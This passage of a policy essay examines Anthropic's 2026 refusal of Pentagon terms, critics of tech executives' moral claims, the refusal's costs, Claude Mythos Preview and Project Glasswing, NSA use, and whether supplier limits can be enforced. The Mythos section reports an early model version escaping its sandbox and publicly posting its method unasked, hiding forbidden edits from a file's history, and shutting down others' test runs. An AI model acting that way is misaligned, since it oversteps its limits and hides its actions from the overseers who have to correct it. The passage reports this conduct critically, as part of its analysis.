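Altman did not defer to the government on everything. In the same exchange on X, he pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", and he called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". If Congress authorized such surveillance and the courts upheld it, a company that kept this pledge would be putting its own reading of the Constitution above theirs, and Hegseth could accuse it of the same thing he accused Anthropic of. Altman and Amodei therefore disagreed more about who should interpret the limits in doubtful cases than about whether a company may ever refuse.

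Altman also raised the possibility of nationalization. He wrote that for a long time he had thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Cassel notes in *Sam Altman wonders* that Altman may not think nationalization is likely, and that he called for a close partnership between governments and the companies building the technology.

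A government project would end reverse regulation, because no supplier could impose terms, but it might not bring the public law that Gantt wants. A classified program under the president could operate with fewer published limits than a company's contract contains, and voters would know even less about the government's choices. Engineers on the project could resign, but secrecy rules might prevent them from explaining why, whereas Amodei was free to publish his refusal, which the country debated for months.

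The Strategist argues that the Pentagon's position, which it sums up as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it", is defensible for today's technology where the military is under civilian democratic oversight. It doubts that this position can last once AI is part of all security and civil life, because governments will then need to be more than customers and occasional regulators. It suggests new forms of partnership between companies and the state. These would make the state partly responsible for building the models as well as using them, so the case for having an outsider set the limits would be stronger than it was in February 2026.

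## Moral claims by technology executives as a bid for power

Some critics care less about whether Anthropic may set limits than about why it wanted to. When Hegseth banned the company, he called its position "corporate virtue-signaling", and some of the administration's opponents also doubt its motives.

In *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, the lawyer Daniel Dobrygowski (2026) asks more broadly why so many technology executives have started talking about right and wrong. He used to lead the World Economic Forum's work on trustworthy technology. Tech Policy Press published his essay on 14 April, ten weeks before Gantt's.

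Dobrygowski doesn't attack Anthropic's sincerity, although the title sounds as if he does. He writes that it is "too easy" to dismiss these disputes as marketing or the moralizing as "mere posturing". Even if executives only want to stand out from their competitors, he thinks the moral questions they raise still need answers.

### Dobrygowski's argument

According to Dobrygowski, founders used to promise that their products would end hunger or defeat oppression. He argues that people stopped believing this after years of security breaches and harm to users, and that executives who wanted to be trusted began to present themselves as moral leaders instead.

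He thinks this matters because business models get "locked in" as a new technology spreads, and he expects early moral decisions about AI to do the same, "possibly for generations to come". He concludes that the morality of technology is "too important to leave only to VCs [venture capitalists] and tech CEOs", and that everyone should have a say, partly through regulation by elected governments. He is fairly hopeful about this because campaigners and religious thinkers have debated technology and human dignity since the Industrial Revolution, long before the executives did.

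Besides Anthropic, he discusses Sam Altman, who attracted money and talent to OpenAI with a mission to save humanity from dangerous AI, and Alex Karp of Palantir, who predicts that AI will save Western civilization. Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen present themselves as defenders of free speech, and the investor Peter Thiel lectures about the Antichrist.

These cases have less in common than Dobrygowski suggests. Anthropic's moral claim came with a restriction on what it would sell, and the restriction lost it a customer, whereas Altman's mission, as Dobrygowski describes it, helped him raise money. But Dobrygowski also notes that Anthropic and Palantir still do business together, and that most of these executives share investors and customers.

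The timing is also a problem for Dobrygowski's account. OpenAI has talked about protecting humanity since it started in 2015, and Amodei left in late 2020 over safety concerns before co-founding Anthropic. Both companies were making moral claims years before the shift he calls "sudden", so his explanation fits Musk and Andreessen better than it fits them.

### What the surveys measured

Dobrygowski supports his first step with two surveys. He writes that in 2025 only 44% of people worldwide expected businesses to use AI in ways they approved of. *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman, does report 44%, but that is the share of people surveyed in 28 countries who said they were comfortable with businesses using AI rather than concerned about it. Dobrygowski also says that less than a third of people in places like the United States trust business uses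 of AI. Edelman (2025) again measured comfort, reporting 32% in the United States and 68% in India.

Dobrygowski's claim that trust in technology "seems to be at an all time low" is wrong for the world as a whole. In the same survey, Edelman found that 76% of people trusted technology companies to do what is right, two points more than in 2015. People also rated the industry more ethical than food, health care, energy or finance. But trust had fallen significantly in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and only 49% of people trusted AI itself. Dobrygowski has good evidence that people are wary of AI, especially in rich English-speaking countries, but not that trust in the people who run technology companies has generally collapsed.

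He quotes the second survey correctly. In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, and 35% expected a negative one. Almost half gave neither answer. Pew surveyed the 5,410 adults in August 2024, long before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

In the same survey, 59% of respondents had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. About six in ten worried more that regulation would be too weak than too strong. Americans therefore seem to want the public rules that Dobrygowski recommends, but they don't expect their government to regulate AI well.

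### How a moral choice could become permanent

Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy at Harvard, describes in Compact how a moral decision might get locked in, which Dobrygowski doesn't explain. He draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in 1999 that software design regulates people by determining what they can do with the software. If millions of people rely on a model that refuses certain requests, the engineers who trained those refusals have in effect made a rule for all of them, and many users will never learn that anyone made a choice.

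Olivier Sylvain (2026), in *I've been studying Big Tech for a long time*, gives a historical example of lock-in, although he doesn't use the term. Sylvain is a law professor at Fordham University who spent two years at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. His example begins in 1996, when the internet activist John Perry Barlow declared that governments had no sovereignty over cyberspace. That year Congress passed Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Its supporters believed platforms would look after their users better than regulators could. Courts later used the law to dismiss cases against dating apps, review sites and platforms that enabled sales of unregistered weapons. The law was still protecting companies when Sylvain wrote in May 2026.

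This history supports Dobrygowski's fear that an early moral claim by technology enthusiasts can last for decades. But Barlow's idea lasted because Congress and the courts adopted it. Public decision-making doesn't remove the danger, because an elected government can also lock in a bad choice, probably more firmly than a company can.

Anthropic's limits lasted only as long as the Pentagon tolerated them, so they were not locked in there. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The all-lawful-uses clause is more likely to last because it is meant for every AI contract, but a later secretary could drop it. Lock-in is a more serious worry for Claude's ordinary users, who can't negotiate over how Anthropic trains it.

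Dobrygowski suspects that some opponents of regulation want to lock in their own choices "before anyone else gets a say". Amodei doesn't fit that description. Compact quotes him saying of the dispute, "I think Congress needs to act here." He added that Congress is slow, and that in the meantime Anthropic can judge what its models do reliably and where the technology is "getting ahead of the law". Anthropic's engineers are well placed to judge reliability, but they have no special expertise on whether the law has fallen behind, which is a political judgment.

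### Whether the motive was commercial

Critics often fail to distinguish the claims that Anthropic refused for commercial reasons, that it gained power by refusing, and that it had no standing to decide. Each claim needs different evidence. Refusing could increase or reduce a company's influence, whether it refused purely for money or on principle.

In his March memorandum, the Pentagon's Emil Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its "own public relations". Jack Poulson, a journalist who had quit Google over a censored search engine for China, suspects a similar motive in The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic's 'AI Safety' Brand*. He thinks the quarrel may be a way to win over Silicon Valley liberals and let employees "still feel welcome in liberal circles".

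Poulson cites Anthropic's long interest in security work as evidence. A leaked booklet from 2023 lists its representatives at a closed workshop with senior CIA officials. The company later hired a Palantir veteran to lead its sales to the US government. The magazine also reports that Claude runs inside Palantir's Maven system, which military planners have used to produce prioritized target lists for strikes in Iran. This record should trouble anyone who thought Anthropic opposed military AI, but it doesn't show that the two limits were insincere, because Amodei openly supported most military uses when he refused the other two.

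*A Cookie for Dario?*, by the technologist Anil Dash (2026), gives a more practical account of the commercial motive. Dash was glad that Anthropic refused but thought it deserved little praise, because he saw refusing to help with war crimes as the least one should expect. He also called the refusal "almost, I would suggest, an easy decision". Programmers like Anthropic partly because they consider it the decent AI company, and its employees are expensive and hard to please. Selling to the Pentagon also requires a lot of paperwork and features that few other customers want.

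His point about employees is plausible. Nossel reports in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* that some of them were alarmed to learn that the military had used Claude in the raid to capture Maduro. His point about paperwork is weaker, because by February 2026 Anthropic already had its security clearances and could have kept the contract by dropping two restrictions.

The court record contains evidence against a purely commercial motive. Both limits were in place long before they brought Anthropic any publicity. In private emails, Amodei gave much the same reasons that he later gave in public. The negotiations continued even after the ban, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them as respectful throughout. A company that wanted a public fight had little reason to keep trying to settle it quietly. But Amodei was also willing to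 make his case in public. He followed his January essay with a New York Times interview on 12 February, during the talks.

Amodei's decision was harder than Dash suggests. The best evidence is that he refused after Hegseth had threatened the designation. He may have thought Hegseth was bluffing or that a court would step in, but he could not have known how customers would react.

### What the refusal cost and what it gained

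The lost contract averaged at most $100 million a year. That was less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year), which was roughly $14 billion in February, according to Particle News.

The government's retaliation threatened much more. In March three Anthropic executives swore to the losses they expected, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists:

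| Business at risk | Executives' estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| A partner's switch to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected revenue |
| Disrupted talks with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| All public sector business | More than $500 million a year |
| All customers, allowing for how broadly each might read the ban | "Multiple billions" of dollars in 2026 |

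The categories overlap, so the amounts can't be added up. The largest amount depends on how many customers thought that using Claude for anything would endanger their government contracts. Some had already reacted, including a financial technology company that halved a $10 million contract and blamed the Pentagon dispute.

The finance chief, Krishna Rao, also feared for Anthropic's funding. In a declaration reproduced in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, he said that the company had raised more than $60 billion from investors and could not train new models without raising more. He also said that a major investor had told him the Pentagon was contacting the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. A commentary in Fortune (2026) on 12 March warned that Anthropic might not remain viable in the United States for much longer if every government contractor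 had to prove that it didn't use Claude.

These were forecasts that the executives made to win an injunction, which required proof of serious harm, so they had strong reason to emphasize the worst case. Judge Lin found the threat real, and her injunction limited the damage. The D.C. Circuit judges, who were considering only the narrower designation, saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by the radio station WFMD.

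Some of the gains came immediately. Nossel writes that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store and reportedly gained a million new users a day. OpenAI, which had taken over the Pentagon business, lost a prominent executive, received a protest letter from employees and saw uninstalls of its app jump by nearly 300%. OpenAI's trouble with its staff suggests that refusing can help a company recruit, though it doesn't show how many people joined Anthropic because it refused. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, so the downloads matter less than they seem to.

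Krishna Rao's fear about investors did not come true. Within months Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, up from $380 billion at the time of the dispute. Particle News put the company's annualized revenue at $47 billion, and Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts it at more than $65 billion for July.

The revenue figures don't establish that the refusal caused this growth. Annualized revenue had already risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, and the later totals don't separate customers who admired the refusal from those who just wanted the models. The reputation is probably worth something, since an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety "central to its brand". The figures show that the refusal did not cripple the company, but they are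 little evidence of why Amodei refused, because he had none of them on 26 February.

### Whether Anthropic gained power

Anthropic has less say over military AI than before. It remains shut out of Pentagon systems, and other suppliers have replaced it on terms that don't include either of its limits in Anthropic's wording. According to Fortune, the Pentagon announced in June that it would no longer depend on a single AI provider. That will make it harder for any supplier to insist on conditions.

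Anthropic's lawsuit drew support from what Dobrygowski calls an "otherwise unlikely coalition" that included rival technology companies, AI researchers and theologians. This influence is closer to the kind of power he has in mind, because he worries that executives will win the moral argument and so decide it for everyone else. But Anthropic won over much of the public and still could not stop its competitors from accepting the Pentagon's clause, so if it was seeking power over the military, it failed.

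### Mixed motives and standing

Anthropic's motives and the effect of its actions don't determine whether it had standing to set limits on military AI. If elected officials should set those limits, as Gantt argues, good motives don't give a company a stronger claim.

Sylvain finds "something to admire" in Anthropic's refusal but calls it "upside down" for a contractor's moral compass to guide policy in a democracy. Normally, he says, officials make companies add safety features, as they did with seatbelts and airbags. He also asks why anyone should trust Anthropic, since it could change its mind about surveillance, weapons or its Mythos model, and "principles have a way of bending under billion-dollar pressure". That is a good reason not to rely on the company, but it is separate from his democratic objection, which would be just as strong if Anthropic could guarantee that it would never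 change its mind.

A mixed motive also doesn't make a limit wrong. If Claude mistook a bus full of refugees for an armored vehicle, the harm to the passengers would be the same whether Amodei had warned about such errors out of conscience or to please his engineers. Dash judges the decision separately from its motives, welcoming it while listing the ways it suited Anthropic. The commercial motive he describes depends on other people's morals, because the refusal could please employees and customers only if they thought it was right.

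A company's motives affect how much to trust its claims. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution, so its statement that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons needs independent testing. The same applies when a supplier that wants Pentagon contracts says its model is ready.

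## The refusals set against Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after Amodei refused Hegseth's terms, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public, largely because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Some critics used the model to argue against the refusal, asking how a company that builds such a model can lecture the Pentagon about dangerous uses of AI.

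Binoy Kampmark, a lecturer at RMIT University in Melbourne, makes the case at length in *Putting the Calamity Makers in Charge* (2026), an essay that CounterPunch published on 19 April and the New Zealand site Scoop also carried. He warns against any company that "exerts moral muscle" while making harmful software and winning praise for the remedy. He combines three accusations: that the maker of a dangerous tool cannot claim moral authority, that Anthropic sells both the danger and the cure, and that it alone decides who gets access. These accusations need different evidence, and some hold up better than others.

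### What Anthropic announced

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Programmers had patched all of these by the time of the announcement.

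Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, also covers the harder task of turning a flaw into a working attack. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, did this with flaws in Firefox only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it reliably. However, the test left out some of the browser's defenses, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs.

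Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It gave the model to eleven named partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

Kampmark emphasizes an incident in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where researchers can test a model safely. A simulated user had told an early version of the model to try to escape, although an op-ed on ArcaMax says it escaped "on its own". The model found a way to the open internet from a system that should have reached only a few services, then emailed the researcher as instructed. It also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. It did not get hold of its own weights (the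 numbers that make up the model) or reach Anthropic's internal systems.

Kampmark mocks Anthropic for calling Mythos Preview its "best-aligned" model and also the one that probably poses the greatest alignment risk. Both claims can be true, because a model that misbehaves less often can still do more damage when it does, and people watch it less closely since it usually gets things right. Anthropic compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

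He would have done better to quote what Anthropic admits about its own testing. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes hid their actions, in one case by keeping forbidden edits out of a file's change history. When a researcher asked one version to end a single test run, it shut down everyone else's similar runs. Anthropic writes that it did not know how risky these versions were when its staff started using them, and that a new 24-hour safety review missed the worst behavior. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, but that Anthropic doesn't claim to have eliminated the problem.

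Kampmark ends with a software engineer's theory that a capable AI agent becomes less predictable the more people restrict it. The system card doesn't support this theory, because the severe incidents came before some of Anthropic's most effective training changes, and the final version of the model behaved better.

### Moral authority and the hydrogen bomb

Kampmark likens Anthropic's reasoning to the American case for building the hydrogen bomb, which was that the Soviet Union would build one if the United States did not. He cites NSC-68, a paper dated 7 April 1950 in which State Department planners formally set out this argument.

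The comparison is fair to a point. Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead". Any competitor in a race can say this, and each one that acts on it gives the others a reason to hurry. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. That fits Anthropic's prediction, but OpenAI was racing against Anthropic, so this doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had held back. Historians likewise can't be sure that American restraint on the hydrogen bomb would have made a difference, as the Soviets tested theirs within a few years.

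The comparison fails because a hydrogen bomb may deter an attack but can't repair anything. When a model finds a flaw in software, the owner has a chance to fix it, and attackers can't use the flaw once the fix is installed.

Kampmark could have made more of another difference that counts against Anthropic. President Truman, who decided to go ahead with the bomb, was an elected official, whereas voters had no say, even indirectly, in whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview.

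*Now, only damage control is possible* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese University of Hong Kong's website, also uses a nuclear comparison and argues that a technology can be dangerous simply because it exists. If so, the argument also applies to GPT-5.5 and every stronger model since, and is no particular reason to single out the company that refused the Pentagon.

If Kampmark is right that Anthropic was reckless to build Mythos Preview, that would be a good reason not to appoint the company as guardian of anything, but it wouldn't justify letting the Pentagon use Claude on Americans' location data. Likewise, a gun maker still has the right to turn away a violent customer.

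Kampmark doesn't side with the Pentagon either. In *Perilous surrender*, an October essay for the Australian journal On Line Opinion, Kampmark (2026) accused the department of "cognitive surrender" to AI. He called the trouble with Anthropic a minor hiccup in its plans, since Grok and a military version of ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. His distrust of both Anthropic and the Pentagon is a reason to want public rules, though he proposed none in April.

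### The parallel charge about jobs

In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Rutter, a retired Army lieutenant colonel who commanded an infantry task force in the Iraq war, draws the same contrast using job losses. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In January 2026 he predicted an "unusually painful" shock to the labor market. Yet Anthropic keeps building and selling the technology as fast as it can. Rutter concludes that a company that knowingly does this to workers cannot claim moral authority over the military.

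Rutter overstates Amodei's forecast. Amodei said AI "could" eliminate those jobs, but Rutter writes "will" in his conclusion. He also accuses Amodei of wanting government action on jobs but not on military AI, although Amodei had said of the Pentagon dispute that Congress needed to act.

Rutter makes a stronger point when he says that Anthropic has not made its growth depend on the retraining programs, income support and taxes on AI companies that Amodei thinks society will need. The company set conditions for the Pentagon but none for employers who use Claude to cut staff. Different rules for the two harms are justified. A government can compensate people who lose their jobs, at least in money, but it can't compensate someone a drone has killed by mistake. It is also easier for a supplier to refuse two named military uses than to refuse job cuts, because the same office software may replace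 one clerk and help another. But these differences don't explain why the harm to workers calls for no restraint by the company at all.

A company can be inconsistent and still be right where it is strict. Rutter himself calls Anthropic's concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance "legitimate". Anthropic could become consistent by restricting its civilian business more, without conceding anything to the Pentagon.

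Rutter doesn't want the Pentagon to dictate terms either. He proposes a standing independent panel with three groups of members: AI companies; military and intelligence leaders; and lawmakers, lawyers, civil liberties advocates and allied governments. It would set binding standards for human control over lethal force, for domestic surveillance in the name of defense, and for audits before any AI system goes into combat. It would also decide what companies owe workers displaced by AI that the government buys. He wants these rules in statutes and treaties because officials can rewrite a procurement contract under political pressure. Congress would have to give the panel its powers, and the companies and the military would both have seats on a panel meant to settle their own dispute.

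### Selling the danger and the cure

Kampmark writes of Anthropic, "They manufacture the danger and the cure." Anthropic made a much cheaper way to find software flaws, which is a danger if criminals or hostile states get hold of it. It did not create the flaw in OpenBSD, which had been there since the late 1990s. Security firms have long paid people to break into their customers' systems for the same defensive purpose, but they cannot make thousands of copies of a human hacker, as Anthropic can of a model.

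In a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, faster than people could check, report and patch them. This partly answered Kampmark's question about whether Anthropic would be as good at fixing flaws as at finding them. Until somebody patches a flaw, an attacker with a comparable model may find it too.

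Anthropic at first gave away most of the access to Mythos Preview as free credits. Once those run out, Glasswing members pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they send to the model and $125 for every million it produces. In October the company opened a wider program that offers qualifying security professionals its most capable models with weaker filters on hacking requests. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests from ordinary customers but is less strict with those it has vetted, which is close to what Kampmark described. It is hard to name a better arrangement for a model that can be used for both attack and defense, since removing the filters for everyone would help criminals, while a hospital's security team could not test its own network if the filters applied to all customers.

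A company that sells protection gains by exaggerating the threat, so the claims about Mythos Preview needed outside tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran some in April. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, described a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to get through the whole of the institute's small, weakly defended company network. But Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, stressed that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

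Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that by mid-May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

Anthropic had also reported in the system card that, in outside testing before the announcement, an early version of the model failed to find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches. The testers' simulated networks also lacked features that real ones often have, such as defensive tools.

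Anthropic's warning that these skills would soon spread has held up. By mid-May OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as the original Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Tests on simulated networks measure skill, so they can't show whether the predicted damage will occur. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* notes the skeptics' point that no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5. That counts against the idea that releasing one such model means immediate disaster, but it doesn't show what will happen as stronger models reach more attackers.

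### Who decides who gets the model

Kampmark complains that the Glasswing partners were of Anthropic's "snobbish choosing", which was largely true in April. The company noted in the system card that even its own safety policy did not require it to withhold the model, so the decision to restrict it was entirely the company's. All eleven named partners were American. The country's top financial officials were left to react to this private decision. Kampmark reports that on the day of the announcement the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large banks to warn them about the risks.

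Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like Glasswing instead. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more members would join from more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with the US government, existing partners and the security industry. The expansion helps the organizations admitted but gives no country a right to access. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, warns that Canada could be locked out of the most capable models and end up in "the second tier of AI".

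Anthropic did not have the final say over who could use its models. On Friday 12 June, ten days after the expansion, it shut off access to two newly released models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Trump administration placed them under export controls, which restrict the transfer of weapons and other sensitive technology to foreigners. Mythos 5 was for vetted organizations. Fable 5, for everyone else, had extra guardrails, and if a user seemed to mean harm, the conversation passed to an older model. Mike Masnick (2026) reports on Techdirt that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's guardrails. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, had tipped off the government.

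This weakens Kampmark's claim that the company alone decides. It also makes the government's position look odd, because the administration was treating Anthropic's models as too dangerous to export while defending a lawsuit in which it called the company itself a security risk. Masnick adds that some investors who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful AI models were now applauding Trump for doing it.

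Kampmark might welcome a government power to stop a dangerous model within days. But export control law governs who may receive a technology, and it is a poor substitute for rules on when a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic eventually asked for a statutory process, and Amodei outlined one in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Labs would have to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing, and the government could block risky training. Such a law would take some of the decisions Kampmark complains about away from the company. It could also restrain officials, if Congress specified the grounds for stopping a model and let the company appeal.

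### The NSA and offensive operations

On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and is part of the Pentagon, which was then telling its offices to remove Anthropic's products. Axios relied on two anonymous sources and didn't know what the agency was doing with the model. Most other users were using it to search their own systems for flaws.

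In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model. Several outlets repeated the story, all relying on that report, but their summaries differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* names China and Iran as places where the agency could use it to break into networks. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency started with its own systems, moved on to testing Microsoft's, and had only begun to explore offensive uses. TechSpot adds that it was unclear whether the model had played any part in a live campaign. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the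 NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement.

The NSA's access to Mythos is fairly well supported because Axios and the Financial Times reported it separately. The claim that the agency is preparing for offensive work is plausible but rests on one newspaper's sources. Nobody has shown that the agency has attacked anyone with Mythos.

If the NSA has used Mythos for offensive cyber operations, such as breaking into an Iranian ministry's network, Anthropic still hasn't crossed its own red lines. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed such operations even before the dispute became public.

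It would be harder to reconcile with what Anthropic wrote in April. The system card describes a release to a few partners "for defensive cybersecurity purposes only". Anthropic had disclosed that it was discussing the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials, so separate terms for the NSA were always possible. But readers of the system card would not have expected Anthropic's engineers to help the agency prepare attacks.

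According to the reply, Anthropic did not break its word, because the two red lines cover little. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, and hacking foreign networks is one way the NSA spies on non-Americans.

The gap in the weapons limit is harder to justify, because Amodei's main argument was that current models are too unreliable to choose targets alone. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a similar warning, urging them not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. An attack on a foreign network carries that risk. A model told to disable a ministry's computers might spread to a hospital on the same network, and its operators might not notice in time to stop it. Yet neither Anthropic's limit nor Directive 3000.09, which excludes cyber operations, requires a person to approve each step of such an attack.

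Anthropic could answer that most cyberattacks kill nobody, that victims can often restore their systems, and that an intelligence agency has a strong incentive to supervise its own hackers closely. These are decent reasons for a looser rule on hacking than on armed drones, but they were better when Anthropic first allowed offensive cyber operations, because Claude was then mediocre at hacking. The same permission covers far more now that a model can attack a company's network from start to finish without help.

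## Whether a supplier's red line can be enforced and kept

To enforce a limit, a supplier has to notice a breach, prove it, and then either withdraw the model or persuade a court to step in. That requires knowing how the customer uses the model. Anthropic reportedly has engineers working inside the NSA, so it may know more about how that agency uses its models than it knew about the rest of the Pentagon. Gantt objects to private limits mainly because nobody elected the people who set them, but he also doubts that they work. He suspects that enforcement may depend on "only the government's good faith", which Anthropic did not trust.

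### Noticing and proving a breach

Suppose the intelligence unit in the earlier example accepts Anthropic's surveillance limit but maps a city's residents anyway. The unit works on a classified network, and the people who can see the work are not allowed to discuss it with outsiders. Gantt thinks Anthropic "almost certainly cannot monitor" what happens on some of these networks. Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* argues that no supplier can practically audit a model once the military has built it into secret work. Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts supports both claims.

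Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in an American air strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Using Claude there would not necessarily have crossed a red line, since people may have chosen the target. But a company that cannot find out whether its model was used in a widely reported strike is unlikely to notice a secret breach.

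Red lines are harder to enforce when the supplier sells through a middleman. Much of the military's use of Claude went through Palantir's software, and Tillipman points out that in such cases the rights and restrictions may be spread over several contracts, some of which the government has not signed. Asking the middleman how the model is used also carries a risk for the supplier. When an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned a contractor about one operation, Michael took it as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software.

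A whistleblower might still tell Anthropic about the city. The company would then have to show that the unit had done what the contract forbids, but it has no right to see the documents it would need, and the contract may not define "mass domestic surveillance". The unit would say it was looking for spies, and it could carry on because, as Tillipman notes, the government is often the only party able to interpret the terms while the work is going on.

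### What termination is worth

The usual response to a broken contract is to end it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which defends the company's Pentagon deal, says that if the government breaks the contract, "we could terminate it". It adds that OpenAI doesn't expect this to happen.

Kat Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, finds that answer astonishing. She grants that OpenAI negotiated technical protections too, but thinks only the freedom to walk away can make the government comply. Anthropic thought it had that freedom. On 26 February, Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another supplier, and a day later the government tried to cut the company off from every military contractor. Duffy concludes that a safety commitment in a military contract is worth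 only as much as the government's willingness to respect the contract and the contractor's rights.

The Pentagon ended the relationship after Anthropic refused new terms. Still, any supplier thinking of leaving now has to consider what happened to Anthropic, which had offered to leave. Duffy wrote before the courts had ruled, and Lin has since held that the government may not use a boycott to punish a supplier for its speech. But Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the narrower designation survived in the D.C. Circuit. A supplier that leaves can therefore still lose its business with military contractors.

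Termination would be a poor remedy even without retaliation, because it comes after the breach and applies to every user. To act against one intelligence unit, Anthropic would have to withdraw Claude from every logistics office that had kept to the terms. Termination might also fail to stop the military from using Claude. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Anthropic cannot switch off the copies it has delivered, so the Pentagon would still have the software after losing permission to use it.

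### What a court could do

Gantt expects federal judges to be "deeply reluctant" to restrain a president's use of AI in military operations. The D.C. Circuit's order of 8 April supports that expectation, because the judges would not even make the military keep an unwanted supplier during a conflict. Lin ruled against the government, but her orders did not affect any military operation.

Contract law offers little more help. Under the usual federal rules, Tillipman explains, a contractor that disagrees with the government must generally keep working and claim money later. Anthropic's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, a looser type of deal outside those rules, in which the parties have only the dispute procedures they wrote into it. A supplier could in principle negotiate better terms, such as a right to suspend access while an arbitrator with a security clearance hears the case.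 The Pentagon is unlikely to agree, since it objected even to making a phone call.

Damages would also be a poor remedy. If the unit maps the city, the people harmed are the residents, who did not sign the contract and probably could not sue under it. Anthropic would struggle to put a figure on its own loss.

### OpenAI's different approach

OpenAI claims to have solved much of this. It signed its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day of the ban, and wrote that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier one, "including Anthropic's". OpenAI lists three red lines: its technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

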